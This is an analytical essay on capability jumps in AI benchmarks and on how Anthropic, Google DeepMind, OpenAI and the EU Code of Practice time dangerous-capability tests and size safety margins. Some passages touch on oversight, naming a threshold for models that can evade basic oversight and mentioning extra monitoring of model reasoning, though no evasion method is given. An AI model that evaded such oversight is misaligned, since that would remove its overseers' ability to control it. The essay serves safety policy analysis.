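Before the June revision, the combined number of Tier 4 problems that models had solved across all runs was a good guide to the next record. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that this count was 13 by January 2026, although the best single run had solved only 9. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15, including 11 of those 13, which brought the combined count to 17. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March.

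This works because a model that solves a problem once in many attempts has most of the ability it needs, and its successor may solve the problem reliably. Models are unlikely to guess FrontierMath answers, which are usually large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) applied the same idea to Tiers 1–3. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, but models had solved 57% at least once over 127 runs. Epoch AI estimated that repeating those runs indefinitely would still leave the total below 70%.

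The estimate allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems. The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, leaving 172, or 57%, that were sound. Models had already solved the same share, though not necessarily the same problems, so they could have been much closer to the limit of the old test than anyone realised. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the revised Tiers 1–3.

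A faulty test is dangerous in a safety framework for the same reason. If a company sets its red line at 80% on a test whose answer key is wrong for a third of the questions, no model can reach it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, which would mean that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

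Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. On arithmetic problems, for example, models seemed to improve abruptly when only an exactly correct answer counted. The same models improved gradually when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one.

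A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 45% |
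| 70% | 2.8% | 94% |
| 80% | 10.7% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises by ten percentage points a year from 50%, its score on the whole task stays under 3% for the first two years. Two years later the score is 35%, and it then climbs to about 90% as the model eliminates its last few errors, even though its progress on each step has not sped up.

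The jump can still do harm even if Schaeffer and his colleagues are right. If an attack needs ten correct steps, the victim's risk depends on the chance of completing all ten, and that chance does rise steeply. Their argument is more useful for warning, because a tester who records the success rate for each step can see progress years before the model completes the task. In the British attack simulations, the average number of completed steps showed this early progress. But this method only works if the tester knows the steps in advance.

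Repeated attempts can give a warning even without a list of steps. At 70% per step, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts almost always include a success. When Epoch AI tried this with GPT-5 on FrontierMath, repeated attempts helped less than the table suggests. Going from one run to two raised the share of problems solved by 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed. A real model often gets stuck on the same step every time, so its attempts are not independent, and 100 failures are weaker evidence than they seem that the next model will also fail.

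### A missing requirement

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a record can jump when a technology finally meets a requirement. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and until 1919 a ship was the fastest way across. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that the record speed for carrying a military payload across the ocean jumped 351 years ahead of its trend.

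Aeroplanes were already fast before they could cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-breaking liners did not average until around 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped when aircraft gained that range, because it then reflected sixteen years of gains in speed at once.

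The transatlantic record alone would have given no warning, but a forecaster could have learned a good deal from trends in aircraft speed and range. Similarly, ARC-AGI-3 scores probably rose so fast because models had some of the necessary skills before they had all of them.

### Computation that suddenly becomes useful

A new method can also turn computing power that people already have into higher scores. With Greenblatt's procedure for ARC-AGI-1, each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so going from one program to 2,000, which takes 11 doublings, was worth about 33 points. Those points were available as soon as the procedure worked, without a better model or a faster chip. The size of such a jump depends on how much unused computing power people can afford to apply.

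First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gives a recent example of higher spending bringing higher scores. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Forecasters can allow for such gains by measuring how scores change with spending, but only for methods that already exist. In 2021, no curve for GPT-2 would have shown how much voting could add on MATH, because writing out the steps still lowered that model's scores.

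### How accurate the forecasts were

Forecasts of general ability have been quite accurate. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would gain 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the projected gain is about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the projection for September 2026 is about 164, with a range of 162 to 167. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

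Astra was therefore close to the trend in general ability even though it more than doubled the record on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness. An accurate forecast of the average across many benchmarks may be of little use for predicting any one of them.

The next models were further above the projection. By November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, and Epoch AI's newsletter that month scored Fable 5.2 at 174. The same projection gives about 166 for November, with a range of 163 to 170, so Fable 5.2 was roughly seven months ahead. Part of that lead may come from changes in the index, because Epoch AI had by then raised its score for the September version of Astra from 166 to 169.

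A single index also hides differences between fields. In September Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but three points higher on software engineering. A company that relied on the general trend to watch for one dangerous ability could easily be wrong by several months.

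Accelerations are harder to recognise while they are happening. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled its pace. With realistic noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where none had occurred, and in some conditions in more than half. On real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen. A company could use such a test to decide when to look more closely, but with this many false alarms, a detection alone is weak evidence of an acceleration.

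Researchers also try to predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller models. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested how well this works when training computation grows tenfold. The typical error was about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks. The larger error is more relevant to red lines, which usually concern a particular ability. Predictions are also especially unreliable before scores start to climb, which is when a safety team most needs them.

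Human forecasters have missed jumps too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Four years later, people still underestimated progress in mathematics. Before Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, gave only a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. Their median forecast was about 68%. Astra reached 97.6% almost four months before the year ended. The traders could not have known how many problems were faulty, although the market's rules allowed for a revised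 version of comparable difficulty.

Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been accurate, as with the one for the main FrontierMath set at the end of 2025. By then, though, scores were already rising steeply, and forecasters had a year of results to work with. The forecasts that failed badly started from scores near zero or looked several years ahead, and nearly all of them were too low.

### How often technologies jump

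Grace reports that AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous pace. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. These jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress.

These rates overstate how often jumps happen in technology generally. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the results as a loose upper bound. The six AI cases are even more biased, because people remember them for being surprising. They are useful for studying how a jump can happen, but not for estimating how often a typical benchmark jumps.

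The low rate of jumps equal to a century of progress is little comfort, because a safety framework also has to worry about much smaller ones. AlexNet and one 2008 chess program were each a few years ahead of trend, which is short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. Jumps of that size would still be enormous for a company that tests every few months.

The circumstances of the jumps may be more useful to know than their frequency. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while other trends, such as the total number of books produced, had 0.7. A feature can jump when somebody suddenly wants more of it and accepts less of something else. In the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which could shoot about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile. The gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, and its main purpose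 was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

This fits Christiano's explanation of the jump in Go, but not the jump in protein structure prediction. Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions her group has not yet answered.

Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. In fourteen of the fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. Mythos Preview may be an exception, but in the months after a jump it would be unwise to assume that the old pace will return.

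### Benchmarks that fell slowly or still stand

Progress on many tests has been much less sudden. Chess programs improved for decades before and after they overtook the best humans. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years even though people found it easy, and programs that predict RNA structure still mostly performed poorly in 2024. On First Proof's research problems, OpenAI's model and the ProofCouncil harness each solved two more out of ten in October 2026 than in the previous round.

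Models that lead the benchmarks can fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Models could solve almost none of another test when Epoch AI published it in September 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected those he considered both important and difficult. A model has 72 hours and $300 for each problem, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

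A score of 3% may be a poor guide to how long the benchmark will last. A model gets no credit for a correct idea unless it can express it in Lean, which can take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Scores might therefore stay low while models get much better at finding proofs, and rise only once they also learn to formalise them.

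Astra also solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets, at a cost of between $363 and $1,384 for each successful attempt. If the same work became four or five times cheaper, all five solutions would fit within the limit. Most of the remaining problems look harder. All 172 of Astra's attempts at them failed, across the original and larger budgets.

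## How safety frameworks space their tests and set their margins

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set numerical triggers for testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as a sixfold increase in effective compute. They have since dropped most of those numbers, and none of the three currently states how far below a red line its warning threshold must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which all three have signed, doesn't state this either.

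The companies had a decent reason for dropping the numbers, since nobody knew how to calculate the right ones. But a rough estimate of the margin needed is still possible.

### Early rules in effective compute and months

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can improve a model without another large training run. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early rules included a buffer, so tests were meant to flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the red line.

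OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its tests had to be easy enough that a model would surely pass them before another sixfold increase, or another three months of fine-tuning progress, could bring it to the red line.

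Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm threshold at about 17 units, so a model at 16 units does not reach it. The next test then comes at 64 units under Anthropic's rule, well before the red line, and at 96 units under Google DeepMind's, which leaves almost no room for a model that is more capable than its effective compute suggests.

The three-month rule would usually have come first. Anthropic gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, effective compute doubles in about four months, quadruples in about seven and a half, and grows sixfold in about ten.

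Neither company clearly explained how to combine progress in effective compute with progress in fine-tuning. A new model with five times the effective compute of the last one and ten weeks of progress in fine-tuning would trigger neither of Google DeepMind's rules, but the two improvements together could use up the whole buffer.

### Anthropic's 2024 admission

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions".

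Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

The smoothness argument is weaker than it sounds. Scores on MATH also rose smoothly with model size until Google changed the training data and the way the model answered, so a smooth relation with scale is a poor guide to what a new method will do. The timing was also unlucky, because a month earlier OpenAI had released o1-mini, which was about ten months ahead of the previous trend on the ECI.

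The elicitation gaps may have mattered more than the missing buffer. Written-out reasoning and repeated attempts both contributed to Minerva's jump on MATH. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low, and began tracking such gaps.

The second version of the policy, published with the review, made three changes:

- The three-month interval became six months, because frequent deadlines had kept staff from improving the tests.
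- Anthropic dropped its rule of spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and aimed instead to match the effort it expected from attackers.
- The sixfold buffer gave way to informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results, and a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

The longer interval is fairly easy to defend. At 14 ECI points a year, an extra three months adds 3.5 points of unobserved progress, and a rushed test can easily miss more than that. Dropping the buffer is harder to defend, because a company that doesn't know how large a margin it needs has reason to choose a generous one.

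Anthropic has since become less confident that abilities change smoothly. The section on misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level.

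The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

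Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

These conditions leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic can still pause in that case, but it has not promised to.

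The policy also no longer requires tests at fixed increases in effective compute. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

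Suppose staff start using an internal model on 2 March, the day after a report's cutoff date. Anthropic could publish that report on 31 March and the next one at the end of September, so the public might not learn about the model for almost seven months, unless Anthropic determined earlier that it was significantly riskier. The 30-day period starts only with that determination, so it does not help if nobody notices the jump.

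The defence of version 3 is that a promise to pause is worth little if a company would abandon it under competitive pressure. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was also meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the Risk Reports have partly done this. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR could publish that criticism because Anthropic had written down its argument and let outsiders examine it.

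### The threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

The first serious test of version 3 was the automated-research threshold, specifically the part about a doubled pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR studied a private version of the report and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the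 threshold had not been crossed by then.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings with the US securities regulator changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

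The day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

The admission of 2 November matters most for red lines. Anthropic recognised an acceleration in its own progress only afterwards, even though it has more data on that progress than anyone else. By the time new models score unusually high on benchmarks, the faster research that produced them has already happened. The policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so the company did not have to wait for those scores.

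Outsiders can't properly check such a forecast. METR shared its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This changes the interpretation of the June scores, which had seemed to show one step up followed by a return to the old pace. The uncertainty in those scores was large, and METR had much more evidence.

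People also disagree about how much AI must help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more computation. If computation grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
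3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up has grown to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Under this model, a tenfold speed-up is enough to double the pace of progress, but in April Anthropic thought doubling it would take a speed-up of about 40 times. Under those assumptions, a speed-up of 12 times would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the gap between the two estimates shows how hard it is to tell whether this red line is near by asking staff how productive they feel.

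Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such models, but it did not oblige the company to stop. On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

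### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. A later version gets another full assessment only if it is materially better and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model acceptable. To check for this, staff screen versions after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shortened dangerous-capability tests.

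This screening works well if dangerous abilities rise with general ones, as they roughly did in Claude Mythos Preview. It could miss a model that has improved mainly in one dangerous field.

An alert threshold can be based on expert judgement as well as test scores. The planned response to an alert will usually involve stronger security and safeguards on use.

Google DeepMind says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the safety buffer, but it does not commit to doing either. These changes would also come too late for a single jump, because the company first has to notice that progress has sped up. The company may also relax an alert threshold if a model reaches it but seems safe and far from the red line.

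In 2024, Google DeepMind promised to pause or take other measures if safeguards weren't ready. It now says instead that it will release a model that has reached a red line only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, it can consider whether competitors already offer a similar ability with weaker protection. Safeguards against misuse are mandatory only for external release, but the company must judge its protection of the model's weights adequate before developing the model further.

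Version 3.1 also introduced *Tracked Capability Levels*, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. There are two so far:

- A model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- A model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

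Reaching a tracked level is a problem in itself, unlike reaching an alert threshold. A tracked level can still serve as an early warning, since a model should normally reach it before the more dangerous level. The company has no tracked level for hacking, so its only early warning there is the alert threshold.

One of the red lines for AI research is hard to use as a warning. In 2024 it covered a model that *could* significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It is now reached when a model *has been used* to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Nobody can confirm that until after it has happened, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold.

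### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the rule about doublings of effective compute and ties tests mainly to releases. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents that it uses only internally, and unexpectedly capable updates. Testers are supposed to get as much out of a model as a realistic attacker could, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses.

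OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches *High*, and during development if it reaches *Critical*. OpenAI said it would halt further development at Critical until it had specified those safeguards. Reaching High therefore gives some warning of Critical, but OpenAI has never said how far apart the two levels are in months or effective compute.

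In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research systems and more monitoring of models' reasoning. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

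The tests gave a warning before the public release, but the model already existed by then, and the framework requires safeguards at this level during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### The EU Code of Practice

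The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models. A company must fully assess such a model before releasing it in the EU, and run lighter tests at trigger points along the way. The company chooses those points, using measures such as time, training computation or stage of development. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

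The Code calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Companies must account for improvements after the assessment, possible under-elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These factors cover most of what went wrong in the cases from MATH to ARC-AGI-3. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach the next danger level, which would give regulators a record of forecasts to compare with results.

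| | What triggers a test or report | Size of the margin | Elicitation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A report every 3–6 months, and a significantly more capable or riskier model | No number | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis; a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Planned releases, major internal agents and unexpectedly capable updates | No number; two danger levels | What a realistic attacker could achieve | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
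| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The first external release of a model, and later material improvements | No number; alert thresholds that the company may adjust | "Appropriate" tools and computation while answering | Closer study and a response plan |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Release, trigger points that the company chooses, and an update at least every six months | "Appropriate", with listed sources of uncertainty | At least the state of the art, matched to realistic attackers | No release, or restrictions, if the risk is unacceptable |

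The EU Code is the strictest of the four on elicitation and the only one with some legal weight, but it still lets the company decide the margin.

### How large a margin would have to be

A model can cross a red line unseen if

$$d < r t + J$$

where *d* is its distance from the line at the last test, *r* is the trend rate of progress, *t* is the time until the next test and *J* is the size of any jump ahead of the trend.

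No real red line is set in ECI points, but the index can show roughly how large a margin needs to be. At 14 points a year, models gain 3.5 points in three months. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend in general ability, so a jump of 5 to 6 points is realistic. To cover both three months of growth and a jump of that size, the margin has to be at least 8.5 to 9.5 points. A model that tests 8 points below the line would be almost seven months from it at the trend rate, but the next model could cross it within three months.

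The table shows the margin needed for a jump of 6 points, at the usual pace and at twice that pace.

| Time between tests | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 months | 9.5 | 13 |
| 6 months | 13 | 20 |

Going from quarterly to monthly tests reduces the margin by only 2.3 points at the usual pace, because the jump stays the same size. Monthly tests do let the company discover the crossing within one month instead of three.

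These margins don't allow for measurement error. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's score extended 3.9 points above the estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would raise the quarterly margin to 13.4 points, or almost a year of ordinary progress.

A company also needs time to respond. If new security measures take six months to build, ability rises by another 7 points in the meantime, so the company needs either an even larger margin or a willingness to pause training. Because a promise to pause partly substitutes for a larger margin, weakening one is riskier when the other is also weak.

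At the usual pace of progress, a margin as large as 13.4 points sets off the alarm nearly a year before a model reaches the line. A company that tracks several dangers could be on alert almost all the time, and its staff might stop taking alerts seriously. This is a fair reason to want adjustable thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the companies publish no margin at all.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year while the ECI rises by 14 points, the old sixfold buffer equals about 11 points. That would have been just enough to cover a quarter's growth between tests plus a jump of 6 points. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, rather than threefold, the same buffer equals only about 9 points and falls slightly short.

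Any such conversion is rough, and an actual danger test would behave differently from a general index. Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering differed by as much as the jump in this example.

### Gains from better prompts and tools

Much of the progress after a test may come from people using the same model more skilfully. Researchers measure such improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. If a better prompt helps a model as much as training it with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

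In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a trained model, including prompting, tools, software around the model, ways to choose among answers, and fine-tuning on better data. On the benchmarks where researchers had tested them, most of these methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

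Suppose a model is just outside a sixfold buffer, so it does not set off the alarm. A fivefold gain takes it most of the way to the red line. A 20-fold gain takes it past the line by a factor of 3.3, which is six or seven months of progress if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

The comparison assumes that the testers had not already used the better method. If they had, their score already includes the gain, and only methods they left out or that nobody has invented yet can use up the buffer. Gains from different methods also don't simply multiply, because the methods may fix the same mistakes. And a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to a dangerous task.

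Later results suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the task. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva with a majority vote beat the 540-billion version with a single answer. Voting therefore helped more than a roughly ninefold increase in model size, a gain that would already exceed the buffer. On the broad ECI, however, GPT-5.5 Pro's extra computation while answering added only about as much as two and a half months of progress, or a factor of 1.6 if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

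Specialised software can do far more on a narrow task. Outsiders used it to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95% within three weeks of the model's release. Even at that benchmark's fast rate of progress, with the odds of success tripling every month, the gain equalled about four and a half months of progress. A buffer meant to cover the three months between quarterly tests would have run out within the first month.

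## Ways to make capability red lines hold when ability jumps

Some proposals would give companies better warning, through wider safety buffers or better tests. Others would reduce the harm from a missed warning, by putting safeguards in place beforehand or limiting what a new model can do at first. None would have caught all six jumps from Go to Claude Mythos Preview. The cheapest proposals mostly change how companies test.

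### Buffers sized from past jumps

A company could work out how far earlier models jumped above the trend, then add that margin to the growth it expects before its next test. The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this, because companies must consider how accurate similar past assessments were.

On general indexes, OpenAI's o1-mini and Claude Mythos Preview each scored 5 to 6 points above the trend. A 10-point buffer would have covered either jump plus three months of ordinary growth.

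It is much harder to set a buffer from the history of a single benchmark. In 2021 MATH had no past jumps to go by, and the next record was 43 points higher. In the protein contests, the best median score on hard targets rose by about 19 points from 2016 to 2018 and by 28 points in the next two years, so a buffer as wide as the earlier gain would have been too small. A company would probably do better to pool jumps from many benchmarks than to rely on one benchmark's history.

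### A wide and a narrow buffer compared

A wide buffer causes more false alarms. To estimate how many, suppose a company tests a new model every three months. Nine in ten models score 3.5 points higher than their predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the usual growth, and one in ten scores 9.5 points higher because of an extra 6-point jump. Suppose also that there are 2,000 test results, all accurate, spread evenly between 0 and 20 points below a red line, with 100 results per point.

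With a buffer of 4 points, 400 models set off the alert. Of these, 350 are within 3.5 points of the line, and nine tenths of their successors (315) cross it with an ordinary gain. One in ten of the 400 models has a successor that jumps, and all 40 of those successors cross the line. The other 45 alerts are false alarms. Another 550 models are between 4 and 9.5 points from the line and set off no alert, but one in ten of their successors jumps across it, so the company misses 55 crossings.

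| | 4-point buffer | 10-point buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 1,000 |
| Next model crosses the line | 355 | 410 |
| False alarms | 45 | 590 |
| Missed crossings | 55 | 0 |

The wide buffer prevents 55 missed crossings and adds 545 false alarms, or about ten for each extra crossing it catches. It is the better choice if a missed crossing is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. If only one model in twenty jumps, it adds about 21 false alarms for each extra crossing caught. For a danger like a biological weapon, either ratio seems easily worth accepting, as long as an alert leads to closer study rather than an immediate halt.

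Most of these false alarms are also just early. A false alarm here means only that the *next* model stayed below the line. At this pace, any model within 10 points of the line will have a successor that crosses it within nine months, so the company will need its safeguards soon anyway.

The figure of zero missed crossings in the table depends on perfect tests. If the tests underestimate every model by 3 points, models that are really 7 to 9.5 points from the line no longer set off the wide buffer's alert, and the company misses 25 crossings.

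### When an old test result expires

A company could treat a test result as valid only for the setup it tested, including the training method, the harness and the amount of computation per answer. If it changed any of these substantially, it would have to test again.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend that testers decide in advance how many attempts a model gets and keep versions fixed when tracking results over time. They mainly want scores to be comparable, but a safety team could use the same records to see when an old result no longer describes the system in use.

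This rule would have caught Google's Minerva, because of its new training data and majority voting. It would also have caught the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. It would have caught the harness that outsiders built for Sol only if OpenAI had been watching for such work and counted it as a change.

Developers change something almost every week, so a full assessment each time is impractical. They could run a cheap screening test after each change, and a full assessment only if the score moved by more than an agreed amount. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,300 and $49,800 each, which a large AI company can easily afford. Tests that need human experts would be slower and harder to repeat.

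### Testing as hard as an outsider would

Testers should try to draw out at least as much capability from a model as a capable attacker could. The EU Code already requires this, while companies' frameworks are mostly vaguer. Ryan Greenblatt took six days to work out how to raise GPT-4o from 5% to 43% on ARC-AGI-1, and outsiders took less than three weeks to raise Sol from 13% to 95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The developers could plausibly have found much of these gains before release if they had made a serious attempt.

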